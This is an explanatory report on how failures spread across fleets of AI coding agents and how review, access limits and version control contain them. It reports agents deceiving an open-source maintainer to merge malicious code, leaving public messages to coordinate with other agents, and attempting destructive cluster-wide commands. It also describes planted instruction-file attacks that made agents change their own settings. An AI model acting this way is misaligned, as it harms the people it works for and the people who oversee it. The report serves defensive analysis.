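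In simulated markets, agents that shared accurate information made prices more accurate by acting alike. When every agent instead read comments valuing the asset at 25% to 30% below its stated value, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each market used one family of models, so the simulations didn't test whether a mix would have produced smaller errors.

None of this involved code. The misleading comments resemble a bad instruction file in that every agent reads them. But a trading agent can be wrong about only one price at a time, while coding agents work on many different tasks. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern occurs in other fields.

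For code, the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models fail in more similar ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that several weaker models made. Even if more capable models make more similar errors, they can fail together less often because they fail less often individually. For example, two weak models that each fail 30% of the time, independently, fail together 9% of the time, while two stronger models that always fail together do so only 5% of the time if each has a 5% failure rate.

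### Planted instructions and ordinary requests

Models differ more in how they respond to planted instructions. In the mind virus experiments, for example, some models spread an idea that others refused to adopt. The pattern is less clear for malicious code. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that a repository poisoned to defeat one coding agent often affects others too, though the rate varies widely.

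Responses also vary within one model. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's task strongly affected whether planted code succeeded, and that the wording of the request mattered less. They sorted 635 real requests from social media into 15 styles and compared three of those styles with plainly worded requests.

The theft succeeded in 24.2% of runs with plainly worded requests and 19.4% with very short, vague ones. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations, that the short requests led the agent to explore the project more thoroughly and find the planted files, or that they led it to do less. The example they describe in detail supports the second. In that project, the agent ran six test commands after the plain request, including one that reached the planted code, but only two after the short request, neither of which reached it.

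The success rate rose to 26.2% and warnings became less common when requests were full of typos, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one project, the agent found and removed the planted code after a plain request. When the request was badly typed, it read the same file, decided that Java was missing, installed it and ran the build.

If 10,000 agents were exposed to the same files, switching between the plain and short requests would change the number of successful thefts by about 480, and nearly 2,000 would still succeed. Varying the wording is therefore a weaker safeguard than varying the tasks.

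Shared text can also make errors more alike. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew its answers independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared worked examples or a random seed, the number that controls a model's random choices. Instruction files also add the same text to many otherwise separate tasks, though Ali didn't test them.

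### What a mixed fleet would buy

Agents that run the same model will often make the same coding mistakes, particularly on difficult inputs. Agents that run different models will share fewer mistakes, but still far more than if their mistakes were independent. The studies use different measures, so they don't provide a single correlation that a company could apply to its own agents.

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, and any model it might use has a 10% chance of following a particular bad rule. If all the agents run one model, there is a 10% chance that they all follow the rule. If the company divides them equally among four models that respond independently, that chance falls to one in 10,000.

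If half of each model's 10% risk comes from a weakness common to all four, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 5%. That is half the risk of a fleet running a single model, but far above the one in 10,000 that independent failures would give. The average number of affected agents is 1,000 in all three cases, because the mixed fleets have more partial failures.

A partial failure is better than a total one because some agents keep working normally and people get a warning. If agents on one model started turning off certificate checks while agents on other models kept them on, somebody comparing their work could notice the difference. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that every model made.

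Mixing models can also reduce reliability. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the best mixed pair of models reached a reliability of 97% with voting, while the best model alone reached 98%. Most mixed fleets wouldn't use voting, because having three agents do every task costs about three times as much. They would give different tasks to different models, which limits how many agents one model's weakness can affect but doesn't correct mistakes. A company that replaced half of its agents with a weaker model might therefore have more failures on ordinary days but a smaller chance of losing the whole fleet at once.

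## Human review as a barrier

Human review can stop a bad rule before it enters the shared repository, while a mixed fleet limits how many agents follow the rule once it has reached them. On many projects, an agent can propose a change but a person has to merge it. A bad rule that spreads between these repositories has to get past a reviewer each time, so more people have a chance to notice it as it spreads.

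### What review does to the reproduction number

Suppose a harmful change would spread from each affected repository to three others, on average, if nobody checked it. If reviewers catch 80% of the copies, the reproduction number becomes:

3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

The average outbreak then reaches 2.5 repositories, counting the first, and dies out. A lower catch rate would also be enough, since reviewers only have to catch slightly more than two-thirds of harmful changes to bring a reproduction number of 3 below one.

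This calculation assumes that different reviewers miss different things. Suppose instead that there are five equally common kinds of harmful change, and every reviewer catches the same four and misses the fifth. The catch rate is still 80%, but changes of the fifth kind spread as if nobody reviewed them. After five rounds, each original harmful change has led to about 49 new copies on average, compared with 0.08 if the reviewers' misses are independent. A missing safety check could easily be of the fifth kind in a project where the neighbouring code leaves it out too.

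Reviewers also can't catch harmful changes they never look at. If they review a share *c* of all changes and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see, the reproduction number is 3 × (1 − 0.8*c*). This is below one only if they review more than about 83% of changes.

Review does less against common-cause failure, because a bad release of a popular package has to get past the package's maintainers only once, rather than past a new reviewer in every project. If the maintainers catch 80% of bad changes, there will be a fifth as many bad releases, but each will still reach all the projects that install it.

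### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of those requests as written by AI.

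The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company made up most of the difference with AI tools. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. In the formula above, that fall in human review would raise the reproduction number from 0.86 to 1.37. However, the 80% catch rate is an assumption, and the formula leaves out anything the AI tools caught.

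The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may have read those pull requests carefully, but an approval without a comment doesn't show whether they did.

Quality did not suffer on the usual measures. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were busier after merging an AI-written change, but no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reduced review had let through many obvious faults, reverts and fixes should have become more common, so this is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

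The revert rate is weaker evidence about faults that are hard to notice, such as a missing security check, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that merge and revert rates also don't measure outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

The company's figures suggest that roughly 20% to 38% of merged changes had no human review. Of all pull requests, 85% were merged and 32% had no human review, so at least 17% were merged without it, which is a fifth of all merged changes. The share would be 38% if every unreviewed pull request was merged. Late in the period, the company had started to approve some changes automatically.

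### How people review agents' work elsewhere

The human share looks much lower on public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

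These figures include pull requests that nobody merged, and they count a silent approval as no review. Measured the same way, the human share at the company He and colleagues studied would have been about 21%, not 68%, so the two studies' results differ less than they first seem to.

Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people in the same repositories, and the difference in human review almost disappeared. Humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people. Light review is therefore partly an old habit in these projects rather than leniency towards agents. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on pull requests by people.

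Studies disagree about whether reviewers handle agents' work more quickly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. None of these measures shows how long reviewers spent reading the code, and time to merge can include days of waiting.

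Reviewers who trust AI-written code less do not necessarily check it more. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they reported much the same checks for both. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when open-source developers with little ownership of the code worked with AI, their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Without AI, such developers' contributions took longer.

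Review may be weakening most at the companies that build the models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. The paper also found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower for accounts that run automated fleets of agents.

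### Changes that reach no reviewer

Anyone with permission to push to a branch can add a commit directly, without a pull request, unless the project's settings forbid it. The Miasma attacker used a stolen account to add the settings files to Microsoft's durabletask repository this way, so nobody had to approve them. According to Kurmi, the attacker also marked the commit so that the automatic checks would not run. A rule that blocks direct pushes would force such a change into a pull request, provided the stolen account can't override the rule.

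An agent with its user's permissions can do the same. If it finds that it can push its fix to the main branch, it may do so to finish the task, without intending to avoid a reviewer.

A team can also remove the human decision through automatic merging, where software merges any pull request that passes its tests or that an AI reviewer approves. This makes sense for spelling corrections, but the tests in the billing example also passed, and they would not have blocked the rule about certificate checks either.

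Dependency updates often go through a pull request, but the reviewer sees little of the new code there. When a project moves from version 4.2.1 of a package to 4.2.2, the pull request may contain only a few changed lines in the lockfile. The thousands of lines of new code are in the registry, and few reviewers will download and read them. If the project has no lockfile, the update may happen without a pull request.

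Anyone can read the instruction and settings files in a pull request, but reviewers may pay them less attention than code. A 2015 study of reviews at Microsoft, cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), found that build and configuration files attracted fewer useful comments. The study predates instruction files for agents, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a reviewer who sees a line of guidance below four edited test files could easily mistake it for a note rather than an instruction to agents.

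A careful team can close most of these gaps through configuration. But merge rules don't protect against an installation script that runs while the agent is still preparing its pull request.

### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a real case in July 2026 in which review worked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test, run 122 times with several models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

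In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real harm.

The agents were working under unusual conditions. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a badly written prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended limits. Ordinary coding agents would have less reason to attack a stranger's project.

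Even so, human review worked here as its supporters say it should. An agent kept trying to get a change merged, and one attentive person was enough to stop it. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on people staying alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The maintainer was also judging a proposal from outside the project, and maintainers are normally suspicious of those. A reviewer at a company usually sees a change from a colleague's agent, and may have 20 more waiting. One refusal doesn't show how often reviewers in that position would notice a harmful change, especially if nobody intended the harm.

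In another part of the incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. Code review would not have stopped the agents from communicating this way, because nobody has to approve a public message before an agent can read it.

### AI reviewers

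If people can't keep up with the volume, AI reviewers may be able to. They can read every change, and they have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

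The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the humans and Opus 5 would have found 82.1% of the bugs.

The results show that AI reviewers can find many faults that people let through. But the figures of 50% for human reviewers and 72% for AI reviewers are not the share of all bugs that each catches. The human figure comes from how the researchers built the test, and the test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found.

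Taken at face value, a catch rate of 71.9% would reduce a reproduction number of 3 to 0.84. But the rate depends heavily on the repository. On 800 further tasks from two large industrial monorepos, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Even half that drop would leave the best reviewer short of the two-thirds needed to bring the reproduction number down to 1. Fewer than a quarter of the monorepo bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with almost half in the open-source tasks, so the reviewer had to understand more of the project. AI reviewers also did worse on large pull requests and on ones that mixed several kinds of change.

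The reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code, and they sometimes took what was already written as proof that it was right. In one case, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file. In another, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. An agent that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into the code, the comment and the description, so that all three agree when the reviewer compares them.

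### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may also find the same things difficult as the AI author did. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the author makes a mistake on a given task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses that mistake. Both vary from task to task. The share of tasks on which a mistake gets past both is:

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

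The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the author tends to make them.

Suppose that one task in ten is hard. The author makes a mistake on 55% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, which averages 10% across all tasks. The reviewer misses 65% of mistakes on hard tasks and 15% on easy ones, which averages 20% across all tasks. If tasks that were hard for the author were no more likely than others to be hard for the reviewer, mistakes would get past review on 2% of tasks. Because the same tasks are hard for both, mistakes get past review on 4.25% of tasks.

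This reviewer catches 80% of mistakes planted evenly across tasks but only 57.5% of the author's own mistakes. With the lower rate, the reproduction number in the opening calculation would be about 1.3 instead of 0.6. A company that tested its reviewer on planted bugs would wrongly think the spread was under control.

These numbers are invented, and Ghanem hypothesises that models writing, defending and testing the same software will fail together. The test by Yang and colleagues can't settle whether they will, because people wrote many of the old pull requests. Programs by different models often fail on the same inputs, which supports the hypothesis, but agents can also recognise many of their own flaws when asked to look, for example in a separate review.

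Combining reviews from three different models caught 59.8% of the bugs, about the same as combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 60.8% on average. A single run caught 57.3%. Ghanem points out that fixed rules can provide more independence for the faults they cover. For example, a scanner that rejects any code with certificate checks turned off would reject the refund feature whichever model had written or reviewed it, but someone has to think of that rule first.

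People can also check code independently, but their judgment is less independent if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The combined figure of 82.1% may be too high, because it adds the AI's findings to those of people who had reviewed without it.

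### Spending human attention where changes travel furthest

Most changes affect few other agents, so reviewers don't need to read everything with equal care. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review. A company worried about spread could require human review for changes to instruction files, hooks and shared libraries, and for new package versions. If 100 of its 10,000 monthly changes fell into these categories, reviewers would need to read about five carefully each working day.

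Such a rule is useful only if the reviewers understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they can. A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If the people responsible for a quarter of all work couldn't explain it, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

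The list of files that need a careful reader would still leave out most ordinary code, such as the refund feature, and later agents may copy that code.

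## Limited access as a barrier

Limits on access work even if nobody notices a bad change, whereas a reviewer has to notice it to stop it. An agent that can write only to the online shop's repository can't put its rule about certificate checks into anyone else's. Skeptics of correlated catastrophe point out that most agents work on one repository or a few, so a bad change should usually stay where the agent made it. Nagaraj and Lee's model supports the skeptics, since prevention worked much better in it than later review.

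### Controls that keep an agent in one place

By default a coding agent can reach everything its user can, but developers can restrict this in several ways.

Permission rules set what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions treats only the current repository as trusted by default. It should block an agent that searches for other passwords, changes its own permissions or pushes directly to the main branch. A classifier can make mistakes, so it is safer to turn on branch protection as well, which makes the code host reject direct pushes even if the classifier allows them.

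A sandbox uses the operating system to limit an agent's access to files and network connections, so the limits don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists three levels of access for Codex: read-only, writing within the workspace, and full access. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 11 agent programs. Codex and Gemini CLI include sandboxes and Claude Code offers one as an option, but Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Pi have none built in. Pi's developers left one out, arguing that users could mistake a partial sandbox for real protection.

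Separate credentials limit what an agent can reach on other machines. A thief who steals an agent's password for one repository gets only that repository, rather than everything the developer can change. ChainDrop moved between packages by using the broader access that a developer's own password gives. Embrace The Red also recommends putting a passphrase on the keys that developers use to connect to GitHub, so that malware can't push changes by itself.

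Finally, a user or administrator can control changes to the agent's settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking an agent from writing to any configuration file, wherever it is stored, because hooks and helper programs often run outside the sandbox. It also recommends that users approve each exception separately, because a single approval for all later uses isn't an adequate control.

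### How few links join separate projects

Suppose 1,000 teams have ten repositories each, and each team's agents can write to all ten. If no team shares anything with another, a bad change can reach at most ten of the 10,000 repositories.

Now suppose that some randomly chosen pairs of teams are linked, for example by a developer who can write to both teams' repositories or by a small library that both teams maintain. With 250 links, a bad change can reach two teams on average, counting the one where it starts. With 1,000 links, which connect only 0.2% of the possible pairs, about 800 of the teams belong to one large cluster, and a bad change that starts in any of them can reach all the others in the cluster.

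If *c* is the average number of links per team, the share of teams in the large cluster, *S*, satisfies:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

A team is outside the cluster only if none of its links lead to a team inside, which has probability e^(−cS). Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per team, *c*, is 0.5 with 250 links and 2 with 1,000. With 1,000 links, *S* is about 0.80. When *c* is 1 or less, the only solution is *S* = 0, so no cluster contains a sizeable share of the teams. The tipping point is therefore 500 links, where *c* equals 1.

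The example assumes that a bad change always crosses a link. If it crosses only 40% of the time, 1,000 links have the same effect as 400 links that it always crosses. The average number of working links per team falls to 0.8, and the average outbreak reaches about five teams. Access limits can therefore prevent a large outbreak without cutting every link. The mind virus experiments are consistent with this, since ideas spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent.

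Real links aren't random, though. If 800 teams install the same package, that package alone connects as many teams as the 1,000 random links did, and it still connects them if developers lose access to each other's repositories. Machine-wide settings also connect all the projects one developer works on.

Common templates are another possible link. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 10,008 public repositories for copied agent configuration files. It found an exact-duplicate rate of 10.1% after adjusting for forks. In 75.5% of the pairs of copies, the two files belonged to different organisations, though this figure includes forks. A copied template is a weaker link than a package because later mistakes in the original don't reach existing copies.

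Some configuration files do let agents receive new versions of outside software automatically. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, studied 2,660 public repositories with agent setups. Of those that configured helper programs through MCP, a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools, 24.5% declared at least one helper without a fixed version. A bad release of such a helper could reach agents without any change to the repository. The study didn't measure what happened when agents used these setups, so it shows exposure but not harm.

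### One folder's file that changed every later session

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors its customers' AI agents, reported a case in which machine-wide settings linked otherwise separate projects. Its software had stopped a customer's agent from installing a malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Websites can save files there without the user's approval, and nobody knew how this one got there.

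Forever's researchers tested the file by opening Codex in the folder and giving it a task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file. Most tests used a harmless substitute for the malware.

Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that the new settings applied to the whole computer, so sessions started later in other folders and projects also loaded the attacker's addition. If a developer opens Codex once a month in Downloads and 200 times a month in other folders, one bad session in Downloads could affect the next 200 sessions, even if none of the other folders contains a bad file.

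The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, and it worked about half the time. It led the agent to change a setting, which exposed the user's login token, and the researchers used the token to take over the account. According to Help Net Security, the new setting takes effect when Claude Code next starts in the same folder, so the change seems to have reached less of the machine than the Codex change did. But the stolen token works from any machine.

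These success rates come from Forever's own tests, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file. This check supports the first step of the attack but not the 90% figure. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder at least sometimes, but they may not be typical users.

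Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This is a reasonable defence of reading the file, but it is less convincing for the settings change, because an agent can follow a folder's guidance without having permission to change how it behaves in every other folder. NVIDIA's rule about configuration files would have blocked that change.

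### Trust settings in 2026

Agent makers have restricted what a repository's own files can switch on. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reports that Claude Code now ignores project settings that try to turn off its permission prompts or select auto mode. Previously, a developer could have committed one line that removed the prompts for every colleague who copied the repository. Users can still turn the prompts off for themselves, and administrators can do it for a whole company.

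A repository can also contain rules that allow particular commands to run without a prompt. In Claude Code, these rules take effect only after the user has trusted the folder. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an optional block on writes outside the project. When it is on, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve such writes in any mode, even the one that skips most other checks.

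Cursor made a similar change in July 2026. Its command-line agent had been running a setup command from the repository before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Three days after the security company Manifold reported the problem, Cursor changed the agent to run the command only after the user trusts the folder. Manifold says the command still runs outside the sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

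After these changes, a lot depends on the trust prompt, which people can easily accept without reading. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that researchers at Adversa AI found Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all offered trust as the default answer. Even a careful user would trust their own company's repository, and would be right to. Trust prompts therefore help mainly against strangers' code and do little about a colleague's mistake.

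### How often people remove the limits

Many developers turn off the prompts meant to limit their agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Experience doesn't seem to make people stricter. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

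When Claude Code does ask, users approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 people to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

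Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on most of its subscription plans, partly because of this result. The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. But the drop during long sessions is plausible, and it suggests that a prompt before every action is a poor way to keep an agent within its limits.

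In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

One of its successes also shows how much access some agents have. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran. The agent seems to have had enough access for the commands to work, so the company was relying on the classifier rather than on limited access to prevent the damage.

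### Where the limits hold

Access limits are most effective against contagion. If an agent works in a sandbox, has credentials for one repository and can't push to the main branch, it can't carry a mistake into other repositories by itself. Somebody would have to copy the mistake or give another agent access to it. These limits also contain mistakes that a reviewer would miss, because they stop the agent from writing elsewhere whether or not anyone has noticed a mistake.

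Access limits are much weaker against a common cause of failure, such as a bad package that many agents install. They mostly restrict what an agent can change, not what it installs. Auto mode makes an exception for packages that the project already lists, and the agent can install those. It couldn't do much work without this exception, but the exception also lets in a bad release of a listed package. A sandbox could still stop the package's installation script from reading passwords or contacting an attacker, but it wouldn't keep a package with a missing safety check out of the finished product.

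An agent that can change only one repository could still make a mistake that reaches hundreds of projects, if that repository is a monorepo or holds a popular package. The number of repositories an agent can write to is therefore a poor measure of how far its changes can spread, unless we also consider who uses those repositories.

Some links between agents lie outside repositories. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they found each other through a shared package store. The agent's own software is another link. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered version tried to give an attacker remote access to the developer's computer. Cursor estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users.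 The extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it, so permission rules in a user's repositories would not have stopped it.

Controls on access can also cause agents to fail together. Companies can enforce Claude Code's settings centrally, and Anthropic prevents users and projects from overriding them. This stops individual developers from turning off a protection, but it also means that an administrator's overly broad rule applies to every agent in the company.

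Access limits do little inside the project, because the agent has to change code to do its job. Auto mode doesn't check edits to project files, on the grounds that the team can review them through version control. Tuesday's agent could therefore have left the certificate check out of the refund feature without triggering the classifier.

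## Version control and what it cannot undo

The third reply to the argument is that a failure isn't a catastrophe if people can undo it the same day, however many agents took part. Git records every change, so a team that discovers a bad one can revert it. Anthropic lets auto mode skip checks on edits to project files for the same reason.

Git can quickly find a change that broke something. Its bisect command picks a commit halfway through the history, a person or script tests that version, and the search continues in the half that must contain the fault. At the peak rate of Cursor's browser project, agents would make about 24,000 commits in a day, and bisect would need about 15 tests to find the bad one. The history is also hard to lose, because everyone who has downloaded the repository normally has a full copy of the history up to that point. Nagaraj and Lee count overwriting the history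 as clearly irreversible, which seems too strong.

However, bisect needs a test that fails, and the rule about certificate checks passed every test. The record can also mislead, since whoever makes a commit can choose its date and author name. Kurmi found that the Miasma attacker dated the June commit to March 2020, so anyone looking only at recent dates could have missed it.

### What a revert leaves alone

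Wednesday's revert in the billing example removed the bad line from CLAUDE.md and had no effect on the refund code. The same is true of most things outside the reverted files:

| What the bad change affected | After the revert | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the same repository | They return to their earlier contents | Nothing more |
| Forks and copies | They keep the bad version | Each owner updates or edits their copy |
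| Installed packages | They stay on every machine that has them | Reinstalling a good version |
| Running services | They keep running the bad code | Deploying the corrected code |
| Deleted data | It stays deleted | A backup |
| Leaked passwords | They still work for the thief | Replacing them |
| Later work built on the change | It keeps the flaw, or stops working | Editing it |

A revert doesn't even remove a password that somebody committed by mistake, because the old commit stays in the history for anyone to read.

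Withdrawing a release from a registry has similar limits. In March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to PyPI. After the versions were removed from PyPI, LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned that Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, might still contain them if the images were built during the attack. FutureSearch, which analysed the attack, told users to check the caches where their machines keep downloaded packages.

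### Reach against response

The damage from a bad release depends partly on how many people install it before the registry withdraws it. A rough estimate is:

bad downloads = downloads per minute × share that fetch the new release × minutes available

Durabletask gets 417,000 downloads a month, or about ten a minute. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* puts their combined downloads at more than 2 billion a week, or about 198,000 a minute. If every download were of the malicious version, an hour's delay would mean about 600 malicious downloads of durabletask and 12 million of the larger group. To keep malicious downloads below 1,000, Microsoft would have had over an hour and a half to withdraw durabletask, but npm would have had about a third of a second to withdraw the others,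 which is too short for any human response.

Only a fraction of downloads are of the new release. The malicious chalk and debug releases were available for about two hours, during which those packages would normally get about 24 million downloads. Aikido's *We got lucky* cites an estimate by the software company JFrog that the malicious versions were downloaded 2.6 million times, roughly a tenth of the normal total.

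The share was higher for LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads in one day. At that rate, there would have been about 109,000 in the 46 minutes that the bad versions were on PyPI. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports 46,996, or 43% of that. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% didn't restrict its version in a way that would have kept the bad releases out, which probably partly explains the higher share.

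Even downloads of the bad version overstate the number of victims, since one project that builds its code on a clean machine every six minutes would download it 20 times in two hours. The security company Wiz counted cloud environments instead, which is a better measure of how far the code spread. Its *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that 99% of them contained at least one of the targeted packages before the attack, and that the malicious code got into at least 10% within two hours. But the code changed cryptocurrency addresses in web applications, so most of those environments probably lost nothing.

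### Lockfiles and waiting periods

Lockfiles reduce the share of projects that fetch a new release immediately. Fixing the versions of only the packages a project uses directly protects it less, because those packages' own dependencies can still change. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) modelled this weaker approach and found that it fails to protect projects with 498 or more dependencies, about a quarter of the GitHub repositories studied, and can increase their exposure. Fixing versions inside 100 carefully chosen packages worked better, reducing the average spread of a malicious update across npm by nearly 30%.

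Waiting periods can protect a project even when it does update. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a review of ten attacks in which eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. The waits that tools offer range from two hours for automatic updates of VS Code extensions to 21 days for upgrades proposed by the security tool Snyk. Cursor users could get the tampered Claude Code extension for 11 hours, so a two-hour wait would have expired long before that period ended.

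Few projects choose to wait before adopting new package versions. Of 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, 135 had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Many did so only after an automatic checker warned them. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (GitHub, 2026, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*), which should protect far more projects. Security fixes are exempt so that they still arrive quickly.

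The default waiting period covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. Some package managers, including Go's, have no waiting period, so an agent working in a terminal can still use them to install a release that is ten minutes old.

Critics also doubt that waiting to install new releases will work as well once everyone does it. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) objects that past attacks don't show how quickly people would find a bad release if most projects were waiting. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that those who wait rely on others to install first.

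Suppose people notice a fault in a new release only after 1,000 projects have installed it. If ten projects install it each minute, they notice after 100 minutes. If 90% of projects wait three days before installing a new release, noticing the fault takes about 17 hours, and 1,000 projects still install the bad release. The wait changes which projects are affected but not how many. If the package normally gets only one installation a minute, the projects that don't wait would take about a week to reach 1,000, so the others would start installing the release before anyone noticed the fault.

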